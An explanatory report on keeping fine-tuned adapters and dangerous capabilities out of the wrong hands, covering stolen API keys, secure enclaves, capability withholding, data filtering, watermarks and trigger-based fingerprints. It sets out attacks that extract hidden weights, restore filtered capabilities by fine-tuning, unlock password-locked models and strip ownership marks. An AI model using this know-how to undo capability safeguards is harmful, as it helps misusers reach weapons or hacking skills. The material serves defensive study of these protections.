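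### Misuse through valid access

Most people who want to use a hosted adapter don't need the file, because a working API key lets them use it immediately on the host's computers, at someone else's expense.

Criminals already trade in this kind of access. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of thefts known as LLMjacking, in which intruders steal and resell the keys to a company's AI models. Greig quotes Google security researchers who have seen fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day and total $1 million at some organisations. Some groups specialise in breaking in and hand the access to others to sell, so the buyers may have no connection to the break-in.

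Some cyberattackers use resold access to models. CyberScoop reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster and cheaper than before, but not a new kind of attack.

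For an adapter's owner, a stolen key is in some ways less serious than a stolen file, because the owner can revoke the key and check the logs to see how the thief used it. A sudden increase in the bill also reveals the theft. However, someone who wants a particular adapter for a few hundred harmful requests, and not for resale, would hardly affect the bill. They could also collect answers and train a substitute before anybody noticed.

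Owners can make keys harder to misuse by accepting them only from the customer's own network, letting them expire after a few hours, and giving each one access to a single adapter. A thief would then have to work from inside the customer's systems. These measures don't stop customers from misusing an adapter they have permission to use.

Developers have responded to that problem by vetting users. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and in February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who verify their identity and want its models for defensive security work. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's maintainer or an attacker, so developers need information from outside the prompt to establish who is asking and why.

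Defenders found vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, which shows the benefit of such access but not how often approved users did something harmful. A developer would find harmful uses hard to count, for the same reason Shaaban and Elmahallawy give for leaving insiders out of their tests.

Vetting also becomes less effective as a programme grows. Suppose an owner approves a dozen institutes with 50 users each, and each user has a one in a thousand chance per year of misusing the adapter or having their credentials stolen. The chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. With only 60 users, it would be about 6 percent. If the adapter could help someone make a weapon, the owner may need to keep the group very small or have a second person approve sensitive requests.

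### Keeping an adapter on the customer's device

Some customers can't send their data to a server, or need answers without an internet connection. The adapter then has to run on a device they control, and ordinary encryption isn't enough to keep it secret, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them.

A secure enclave decrypts adapters where the device's owner cannot reach them. To get the decryption key, the enclave must first send the adapter owner's server a fingerprint of the software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the fingerprint is right, the server sends the key, and the adapter is never exposed to the device's operating system.

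Enclaves on ordinary devices usually can't use the graphics processor, and running a whole neural network inside one can take up to 50 times as long, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024). Designers have therefore kept only the layers they considered sensitive in the enclave and run the rest on the graphics processor, where the device's owner can read them.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues attacked several of these designs and found them much less safe than believed. The designers had fine-tuned a public model and then chosen which parts to hide, so the exposed layers contained some of what the model had learned in fine-tuning. An attacker could copy those layers, fill the gaps with the corresponding layers of the public model, and repair the result with a little training. No fixed choice of layers to hide worked well for every model and dataset.

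Their fix, TEESlice, chooses the split before training. The public model stays frozen on the graphics processor, and training changes only small private pieces that run in the enclave, so the attacker can read only what is already public. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as running all of it in the enclave, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier split designs and no loss of accuracy. A follow-up paper, *TEESlice* (2024), reported similar protection for large language models.

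A LoRA adapter on a public base model already has this structure, with W outside the enclave and B and A inside. But the data that passes between the two parts can reveal the hidden weights. Suppose the device's owner can see each input x to an adapted matrix and the adapter's output ΔWx. If x has 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent inputs are enough to solve for ΔW, apart from rounding errors. Every token supplies one input, so a few thousand words of text could reveal the adapter. The attacks in the VeilTune study exploited a similar leak.

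TEESlice prevents this by masking the data. To get Wx from the graphics processor without revealing x, the enclave picks a random vector m and sends x + m. The processor returns W(x + m), and the enclave subtracts Wm, which it computed in advance. With single numbers, if W is 3, x is 5 and m is 40, the enclave sends 45, gets back 135 and subtracts 120 to get 15. This works only for linear steps, so the enclave must do the nonlinear ones itself, and the constant exchange of data takes time.

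Other designs scramble the private weights before putting them on the graphics processor. *Game of Arrows* (2025) broke the lightweight scrambling methods it tested by matching the direction of each scrambled row to a row in the public base model, much as Guo and colleagues did with disguised models. The attack recovered the private weights with over 98 percent accuracy. The paper's replacement method resisted the attack and ran 2.83 times as fast as putting the whole model in the enclave, a far smaller saving than TEESlice's.

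Physical access is a further weakness. In 2025, *TEE.fail* described an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to the memory. An attacker with a manufacturer's signing key can fake the proof that an owner's server requires. A data centre can restrict physical access to its machines, but a customer who wants to copy an adapter can take the device apart at home. Phones use different chips, so the same equipment wouldn't work on them.

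Even a perfect enclave protects only the adapter file. The customer can still send the adapter any query and record the answers, with no limit on queries unless the enclave enforces one, and the owner may never see a log. The owner can regain some control by using a key that expires unless the device connects every week to renew it. If the owner discovers misuse, it can then cut off the customer's access by refusing the next renewal.

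## Does withholding work better when the public model lacks the capability?

Withholding works better when the public model lacks the capability, provided outsiders can't easily restore it through training. Many adapters only bring out an ability the base model already has, so withholding them protects less. A developer who controls the base model can improve protection by choosing which capabilities to put in the public weights and which to keep in the withheld part.

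Three designs from 2026 withhold capabilities in different ways. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues proposed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM collects knowledge of each hazardous subject in a removable module during pretraining. The Tiered Language Models of El Feghali and colleagues contain a second, private model that appears only when a secret key rearranges some of the weights. *LoREnc*, from researchers at Samsung, removes the most important part of a finished base model and puts it in the protected adapter.

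| Design | What the owner withholds | How the owner makes it | What fine-tuning restored in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | A small module for each subject | Steers each subject's data into its own module during pretraining | 38% of the gap to a model trained on everything, using 128 stories per topic |
| Tiered Language Models | A key that rearranges about 5% of the weights | Pretrains both arrangements together, then trains the private one on private data | None of the 200 private facts that the attacker didn't already have |
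| LoREnc | The strongest directions in the base weights | Subtracts them from a finished model and adds them to the adapter | 76% of the lost score for matching pictures to captions, using 100,000 images |

The tests measured different things, so the last column doesn't rank the designs.

### Removable modules

GRAM places small modules next to the MLP in every layer. The layer's output for an input h is

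E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

E₁ is the core MLP, which always runs. Each other E is the module for one subject, and its m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training depends on a label that gives the subject of each batch of text:

1. For general text, the software runs and updates the core. Some of the time it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
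2. For virology text, it runs the core and the virology module together. It always updates the module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time.
3. To remove virology from the finished model, the owner leaves that module out.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model without the unwanted text. They also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method that retrains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. In a fourth method, they trained a LoRA adapter for each subject, as with an ordinary withheld adapter, but on a base model pretrained only on general text that excluded those subjects.

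They scored each model by how well it predicted text and converted the result into a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model did 77 percent of the way through its training. These are the ratios for models with about 26 million weights, trained on two million children's stories with four removable topics:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
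|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high because most of a story about aliens is ordinary English. The difference is easier to see in the stories. One test story began with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued it with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

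The last column shows what happened when the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 stories from each removed topic. The unlearned model recovered almost completely, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models, which had never been trained on the topic. The LoRA method has the lowest ratios for removed topics, but its base model was also worse at general stories, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

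Choosing how often virology text updates the core involves a trade-off between protection and performance on the topics that are kept. In the story experiments, the ratio for removed topics after fine-tuning was 0.78 when those topics never updated the core and 0.97, which is hardly any protection, when they always did. Always updating the core also raised the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, because the shared weights learned something useful from every topic.

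### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general data from web text, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text and a module of 49 million weights.

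GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of data filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. They needed a fifth of the compute, because filtering requires a separate model for each of the five combinations tested. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens again reversed most of the unlearning. When Roland and colleagues left out a module, the model's predictions got worse mainly on specialised words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes.

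Withholding an ordinary LoRA adapter protected the subject about as well as withholding a GRAM module, because the base model hadn't learned the subject. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped the training methods, using GRAM's with LoRA adapters and LoRA's with GRAM modules. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module.

GRAM did have two advantages. Its modules worked well together, while LoRA adapters generally got worse when more than one was active. An owner with four modules could therefore offer 16 combinations of subjects from one model. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat all unlabelled text as general. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology,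 unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module instead of the core. Tolerance for missing labels could matter a lot in practice because no one can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

### What it takes to relearn the subject

Roland and colleagues used only one amount of fine-tuning data in each experiment, so their results don't show how recovery grows as an adversary collects more data. They varied model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that larger models resisted fine-tuning better, whether the method was GRAM, LoRA or filtering.

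However, the adversary got weaker relative to the model as model size increased, because the fine-tuning data stayed at about half a million tokens while the developer's training data grew. Those tokens equaled about 22 percent of the training data on a subject for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest. A real adversary would use as many papers as they could find. Roland and colleagues say that even filtered models should partly recover the capability with much more data or computing.

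An adversary could do it with their LoRA method. They used it to teach virology to a model that had not been trained on the subject, with about 40 million tokens of virology papers and a similar amount of general text, which together equal about 0.5 percent of the tokens used in pretraining. The papers came from Europe PMC, a public archive, so if the developer published the base model and withheld the adapter, someone else could probably train an equally good one on the same papers. At 0.5 percent of the pretraining cost, a substitute adapter for a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would cost around $500,000. That is far more than the $200 it took to remove Llama 2's refusals, but a government or a large company could easily afford it.

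*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of larger models, found stronger resistance to fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could answer questions about dangerous biology, while Roland and colleagues measured how well models predicted scientific papers. The two results are compatible, because a model may learn to predict the wording of a field well before it can answer hard questions about it.

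### A secret arrangement of public weights

El Feghali and colleagues object to holding back any weights from an open release. They publish every weight and withhold only the instructions for arranging some of them.

In an earlier approach, developers trained models to behave like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. El Feghali and colleagues report that Greenblatt and colleagues broke such locks in 2024 by fine-tuning the models on a small number of demonstrations of the locked behaviour. The models already had the capability, and the password was only one way to bring it out.

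In a Tiered Language Model, the key is a list of swaps between layers. For example, it might exchange the 12th neuron in layer 3 with the 700th in layer 9, or an attention head in one layer with a head in another. The swaps involve about 5 percent of the weights. Rearranging an ordinary model this way would simply break it, so the developer has to train for both arrangements from the start:

1. Pretrain the public and the keyed arrangement on the same public text. Both arrangements update the 95 percent of weights that stay in place, but only the keyed one updates the movable weights. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the weights that stay put.
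2. Freeze the 95 percent and train the movable weights on private data, in the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public arrangement's predictions.

The keyed arrangement needs an update only about once every 20 steps, which adds around 5 percent to the compute used for pretraining. The public arrangement also needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same accuracy.

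El Feghali and colleagues tested the design with three kinds of private data:

| Private data | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million weights | Predicted Spanish better and better | No improvement |
| Alpaca instructions | 650 million weights | Won more than 85% of comparisons | Won about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million weights | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

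Another model has three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each higher level of access includes the languages of the levels below it.

The keys are much smaller than LoRA adapters. For the 650-million-weight model, the key takes up 12.7 KiB, while an adapter with 1 percent of the model's weights takes up 11 MiB. In the smaller model, an adapter of the same relative size did about as well on Spanish as the keyed arrangement. For a model with 100 billion weights, the calculated sizes are 266 KiB for the key and 1.9 GiB for the adapter.

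A small key is easy to send to approved users but also easy to leak. If an approved user posts it online, anyone who has downloaded the model can unlock it. The owner can revoke access to a hosted adapter but not a leaked key.

### Attacks on the key

In the first attack, El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public arrangement on 200 of the 400 biographies and asked it about the other 200. After 100 passes through the data, it got none right, the same score as two models that had never seen any of the biographies, so the private facts didn't leak into the public arrangement.

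This test suits the design because learning one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone guess another's. For Spanish and instruction-following, however, an attacker can ignore the key and train the public arrangement on public data, such as Spanish web pages or Alpaca. None of the paper's three attacks tried this, although it is the obvious way to bypass the protection for any capability with public training data.

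The second attack assumed that the attacker had part of the key. The researchers applied random portions of the correct swaps and found that the model recalled almost nothing until they had applied more than 90 percent of them. An attacker with 85 percent of the key was hardly better off than one with 5 percent.

An attacker searching for the key may get more feedback than this test measured. The keyed arrangement also learned ordinary English, so an attacker could try swaps one at a time and check whether each one slightly improves the model's predictions of English text. Nobody has shown that this would work, but El Feghali and colleagues say they haven't tested structured searches for the key and have no proof of security.

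The third attack used the weights' size to look for the movable ones. A simple detector found many of them but made many errors. Its F1 score was 54 percent, where 100 percent would mean finding them all without a false alarm. The detector didn't reveal where the key moves these weights.

Publishing the scrambled weights therefore carries a risk that withholding an adapter doesn't. The public file contains everything the private arrangement learned, so anyone who finds a better attack in five years can use it on copies downloaded today. Attackers have no comparable file to analyse if the adapter has never left the owner's server.

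### Moving part of the base model into the adapter

GRAM and Tiered Language Models require the developer to pretrain a new model. *LoREnc* works on a finished one and needs no training data. For each protected matrix W, it takes the few strongest pieces of the singular value decomposition, whose sum is L. The owner publishes W − L and adds L to the adapter's update BA. An approved user gets the original result because

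(W − L) + (L + BA) = W + BA

If W has rows (10, 0) and (0, 2), it turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 2). Removing its strongest piece, which has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), changes that output to (0, 2), so every later layer receives the wrong numbers.

The new adapter contains L, so *LoREnc* protects it too. It decomposes the adapter again, keeps the strongest directions in a secure enclave as a key, and stores the rest on the device in disguised form. Neither the published base nor the stored adapter works properly without the key.

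In the paper's tests, removing four directions from each matrix was enough to ruin the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. GPT-2, an old language model, responded to a prompt by repeating the same few characters. Approved users got the original output, and the extra calculation added only 0.2 percent to the running time on a smartphone.

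The paper also claims resilience against fine-tuning, but its own results are less reassuring. An attacker who trained the damaged model on 100,000 captioned images raised the score from 0.118 to 0.231, which restored 76 percent of what the protection had removed. Removing more directions made recovery harder but slowed down approved users:

| Directions removed per matrix | Score after removal | After 1,000 images | After 100,000 images | Share of the loss restored | Extra time on a phone |
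|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.249 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.231 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.220 | 66% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.187 | 41% | 28% |

The attacker went through the images only once, and the scores were still rising as the amount of data increased. But *LoREnc* held up better than NNSplitter, an older method that the paper tested in the same way. A model protected by NNSplitter returned to the original score of 0.267 after only 1,000 images.

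The damage is easy to repair because little is missing. The missing part is four directions per matrix, or about 1.7 million numbers in a model with 873 million weights. The published weights still contain nearly everything Stable Diffusion learned about dogs, cars and aeroplanes, and fine-tuning only has to make it usable again. Because the missing part of each matrix has rank four, an attacker who knew the design could train a rank-four adapter to replace it.

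The attacks all used public models, which makes the results easy to check. But anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion and ignore the damaged copy, so the method is useful only for a base model that its owner has never released.

### Filtering at full scale

In October 2026, Moonshot applied data filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion weights. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

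Moonshot had also trained a version without these cuts, so it could measure their effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
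| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. It also kept K3.1 Pro's performance below that of an open-weight model that people could already use, which fits Moonshot's aim. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of that improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot kept, such as general programming. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. K3.1 Pro also extends K3, so it may have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

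Later tests by the British government suggest that the remaining ability is considerable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June under strict access controls. The two did about equally well on three new simulated company networks, though neither completed the hardest. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

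In an evaluation published by the American standards agency NIST, the previous model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Those tests used a different network, so the comparison with the newer model is rough, but Moonshot's open-weight models evidently got much better at hacking while the company was trying to limit that ability.

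If Moonshot had kept the unfiltered version on its servers for approved users, it would have withheld very little, because the public model could already complete 90% as many of the tasks. The same would be true of withholding an adapter trained on the missing hacking data.

### Do results from small models carry over?

The small experiments and the Kimi case seem to conflict. Roland and colleagues found that removing a subject had more effect as models got larger. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns details that only the specialised text contains. Kimi K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger than their largest model, yet removing hacking material had only a modest effect.

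One explanation is that the experiments measured different kinds of capability. Predicting a virology paper depends on specialised facts, and a model can't work out the name of an unfamiliar protein from general knowledge. Breaking into a computer depends more on skills such as reading code, planning and learning from failed attempts, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful capability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

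If this explanation is right, withholding should work better for the details of an unpublished laboratory procedure than for hacking. It may also become less effective as models improve at reasoning, because they could infer some of the missing steps.

Roland and colleagues tested only pretrained models, and they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation. The Tiered Language Models are even smaller, and their private capabilities were harmless stand-ins. El Feghali and colleagues say larger models might leak in new ways.

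### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

An adversary who has the information missing from a filtered model can supply it without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss are consistent with this, since much of the model's improvement in biology came from web browsing.

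Prompts can now hold as much text as several long books. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a limit of one million tokens. The 40 million tokens of virology papers in the GRAM experiments would not fit, but a single task needs only a small part of them, and a search tool can find the relevant passages. If the weights are public, the adversary can do all this on their own computer, where the developer can't see the documents or the answers.

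Filtering still makes the adversary's work harder. They have to know which documents they need, find them and recognise the unreliable ones, which a novice may be unable to do. A page of instructions is also of limited use to a model without the background knowledge to interpret the terms, and some expertise, such as noticing a mistake in a laboratory procedure, is hard to write down.

None of this helps an adversary who doesn't have the documents. The 400 invented biographies would all fit into one prompt, but the adversary would need to have them already. A million tokens of public textbooks can't replace the confidential engineering records in the earlier example.

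## What can an owner do once an adapter has been copied?

Once someone has copied an adapter, its owner can't switch the copy off but may be able to prove where it came from. Proof is useful only if somebody acts on it, as a model-sharing site could by removing the file or a court could by ordering the copier to pay damages. To make proof easier, an owner can hide a signal, called a watermark or fingerprint, in the adapter before anyone else gets it. An owner who is more worried about harm can edit the adapter before sharing it, so that every copy resists certain uses.

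### Where owners hide the signal

An owner can hide a mark of ownership in the adapter's weights. With *SEAL* (2025), the owner trains the adapter as a product of three matrices, BCA, where C is a fixed secret matrix called a passport. The owner then folds C into the other two matrices, so the published file looks like an ordinary adapter, and keeps a second passport for proving ownership. A thief can replace the two published matrices with another pair that has the same product, so a mark in the weights is dependable only if the owner can find it in the product.

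The signal can also be a secret response. The owner trains the model to give a particular answer to an odd input, called a trigger, and later tries that input on a suspect model. For image adapters, the owner can instead put a faint pattern in every picture the model generates. The choice determines what evidence the owner will need:

| What the owner can get hold of | Mark in the weights | Trigger | Pattern in every image |
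|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect file | Works | Works | Works |
| Answers to the owner's own queries | No use | Works | Works |
| Only pictures that someone posted online | No use | No use | Works |
| Nothing, because the copy runs privately | No use | No use | No use |

An owner may not need a mark if the copy is exact. If the owner has the suspect file, they can compare its weights directly with the original's. Otherwise, they can use Yao and colleagues' linkage method, which had an AUC of 0.940, to compare logits from their own service and the suspect one.

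### Reading a message from a picture

Early watermarking software for image generators stamped the finished picture, and anyone running the model could delete that step. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, moved the mark into the U-Net, the part of Stable Diffusion that does most of the work of generating a picture. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an encoder that turns a 48-bit message into a faint pattern, and a decoder that reads the message from a picture.
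2. Train a LoRA adapter that makes the model add this pattern to whatever it generates.
3. Merge the adapter into the model before publishing it.

The adapter's update is BSA, where S is a diagonal matrix computed from the message. The owner can give each customer a different message by changing S, without retraining.

To test a suspicious picture, the owner decodes 48 bits and counts how many match the registered message. About 24 would match by chance. To keep false matches below one in a million, the owner must require at least 41 matches. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.0 percent of marked pictures passed this test, and 90.6 percent passed after distortions such as compression and cropping. The most damaging distortion was adding noise and letting a clean diffusion model remove it, after which only 75 to 78 percent passed. Adding another LoRA adapter to a marked model left about 93 percent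 of the bits correct. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a marked model to remove the mark, and report that the model lost its customised style as a result.

Two customers can do more damage by averaging their copies. The decoder still read the bits on which their messages agreed almost every time, but the result was random where they differed. Two random 48-bit messages agree on about 24 bits, so the averaged model would match each customer's message on about 36, too few to pass. If the messages were designed for this purpose, the owner could still identify the pair from the bits they share.

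The false-match rate also rises with the number of messages the owner checks. If a platform compared an unmarked picture with a million registered messages, it would find a false match about a quarter of the time, even with the 41-bit threshold.

### Marking the adapter itself

A mark merged into a base model doesn't protect an adapter shared separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the style and the mark together in one adapter in *AuthenLoRA*. In their tests, the decoder detected the mark in every undistorted picture and in 96.2 percent of distorted ones. After they merged the adapter with five public style adapters, the decoder still read more than 90 percent of the mark's bits correctly. Neither setting 70 percent of the adapter's weights to zero nor rounding them to 4 bits prevented detection. Shi and colleagues didn't test negation (subtracting the adapter instead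 of adding it) or further fine-tuning.

The mark takes up space, and the standard version has rank 320 and a 413 MB file. Detection still worked every time at rank 64, with an 83 MB file, but failed completely at rank 32.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often decoders detect a watermark in unmarked pictures, counting any message other than all zeros or all ones as a watermark. By that standard, AquaLoRA's decoder detected a watermark in every unmarked picture, and AuthenLoRA's in 1.15 percent of them. This doesn't contradict AquaLoRA's one-in-a-million rate, which is for matching one particular message. But an owner who accuses someone because a decoder detected a watermark of any kind will sometimes be wrong.

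Later tests found lower detection rates for both methods. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting AuthenLoRA's mark in 91 to 93 percent of undistorted pictures and AquaLoRA's in 73 to 75 percent. The comparison may favour the paper's own method, which scored 100 percent. With that method, a creator trains one watermark adapter and adds it to every adapter they release. This saves retraining, but someone with several of the creator's files might be able to isolate the mark by looking for what the files have in common. The paper doesn't consider this attack.

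### Triggers that work after negation

Developers sometimes subtract an adapter from a model to remove a skill or an unwanted behavior. This reverses the adapter's effect, including that of any watermark it carries. Lv, Xiahou and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary watermark trigger this way in *LoRAGuard*, and its success rate fell almost to zero.

Their solution uses two triggers. If T is the update for the adapter's real task, the published update is

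T + P − N

where P responds to the first trigger and N to the second. Adding the adapter to a model activates P. Subtracting it changes the signs to −T − P + N, which activates N. Lv and colleagues trained both triggers with unrelated adapters attached, so that they would also work in a merged model.

They tested this on an adapter that classifies film reviews with Flan-T5. The trigger "rdc" makes the adapted model answer "negative", and "tfv" makes the model answer "positive" if someone has subtracted the adapter. With three other adapters attached, both triggers worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews changed by less than one percentage point. With nine attached, one trigger still worked every time and the other worked 68 percent of the time. An unmarked model would give the expected answer about half the time if the reviews were evenly split between positive and negative, so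 the 68 percent is weaker evidence than it looks.

Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked adapter on 1,500 film reviews and report that the triggers remained effective. In a similar test with Stable Diffusion, they used only about ten pictures. A thief with more data might have more success in removing the mark.

### A fingerprint with its own adapter

An owner can also train a fingerprint into a language-model adapter. In *Hey, That's My Model!*, Russinovich and Salem (2024) did this with adapters for three models. They needed at most two attempts to establish ownership, and performance fell by less than 2 percent.

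A company with many models would have to repeat this fingerprint training for each one. In *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the fingerprint in its own adapter. The owner trains this adapter once on a base model, then merges it into models derived from that base. Merging matters because a thief could leave out a separate adapter file.

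Fingerprints trained on Llama 2 7B were transferred to WizardMath 7B, a mathematics model built on Llama 2. The triggers came from two older methods, IF and UTF, and every trigger worked. IF triggers also worked every time in seven other models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Further fine-tuning was a harder test. The table shows the share of triggers that still worked in WizardMath afterwards, for fingerprints trained directly in that model and for those transferred from Llama 2:

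| Fine-tuning data | IF, direct | IF, transferred | UTF, direct | UTF, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 3,000 examples | 0% | 70% | 55% | 25% |
| Alpaca, 10,000 | 0% | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 0% | 90% | 25% | 35% |
| Dolly, 10,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ShareGPT, 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Xu and colleagues summarise the transferred IF results as 50 to 90 percent, but that range leaves out the two ShareGPT runs, where every trigger failed. In a Mistral model, the direct version did at least as well as the transferred one on every dataset. However, the owner doesn't need every trigger to work. Models without the fingerprint never gave the secret answers, so even a 20 percent success rate would be strong evidence.

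Merging also weakened the fingerprints. When Xu and colleagues merged the marked WizardMath equally with Llama 2's chat model by adding their weight updates, none of the transferred IF triggers worked and 55 percent of the UTF triggers did. A thief could also remove fingerprints with MEraser, a method Xu and colleagues cite, in which someone trains an adapter to remove them from one base model and then applies it to related models.

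They also found that two fingerprints can work in the same model without interfering. This helps owners, but it also lets a thief add a second fingerprint and claim the adapter. To show who had it first, the owner needs a dated record, such as one created by depositing the adapter and its triggers with a third party before release.

### Substitutes trained on the answers

A substitute trained on a hosted model's answers has its own weights, so a mark in the original's weights doesn't pass to it.

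Triggers probably don't pass to a substitute model either, unless the copier happens to use them. A person collecting answers about film reviews has no reason to type "rdc", so the substitute's training data won't contain the secret response. Lv and colleagues did not test this kind of copying. They suggest borrowing from older watermarks that make a model process triggers and ordinary inputs in similar ways, so that a substitute learns both together.

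A pattern in every image is more likely to pass to a substitute, because the copier's training pictures all contain it. AuthenLoRA learns its mark from training data that contains the pattern. But this approach failed when Feng and colleagues trained AquaLoRA with the standard method for image models. The decoder read 48 percent of the bits correctly, no better than chance. A substitute should have an easier task, because it would see the same message in every picture, while their adapter had to learn to represent any 48-bit message. Neither team's robustness tests include a substitute, so it isn't clear how often the mark would pass to one.

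When generating text, a host can favour words from a "green" list that changes with the preceding word, then use a statistical test for an excess of green words. A substitute model trained on enough of this text could pick up the same preference. But because the host applies the preference during generation, someone who steals the adapter can run it without the preference.

Finding the mark in a substitute doesn't prove that someone stole the adapter file, because the person who trained the substitute may have collected marked pictures from the web without knowing where they came from.

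### Editing an adapter before sharing it

Marks don't make an adapter any less harmful. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, consider someone who shares an adapter for a face or an art style but doesn't want others to make sexual or violent pictures with it. The creator tells the sharing platform which concept to block, and the platform edits the adapter before publishing it:

1. A language model lists synonyms and antonyms of the unwanted concept, and the image model's text encoder turns them into vectors.
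2. The platform adjusts the adapter in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It makes the following quantity as small as possible:

 ‖u(W + αΔŴ) − s(W + αΔW)‖² + η‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖²

Here u is the unwanted concept, s is a safe replacement, ΔW is the original update and ΔŴ is the edited one. Before each adjustment, the platform shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most weakens the block, so that the block also covers related wording. A singular value decomposition then reduces the result to the original rank.

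If u is "nude" and s is "clothed", the first term makes the edited model respond to "nude" as the original responded to "clothed". The second term limits how much the adapter changes. Editing takes about 14 seconds and doesn't require the creator's private pictures.

Chen and colleagues asked for nude images with two style adapters on three base models, and scored the results with an automatic nudity detector:

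| Base model | Style | Original adapter | Edited adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3D rendering | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pixel art | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 3D rendering | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| DreamShaper | Pixel art | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 3D rendering | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Realistic Vision | Pixel art | 0.59 | 0.09 |

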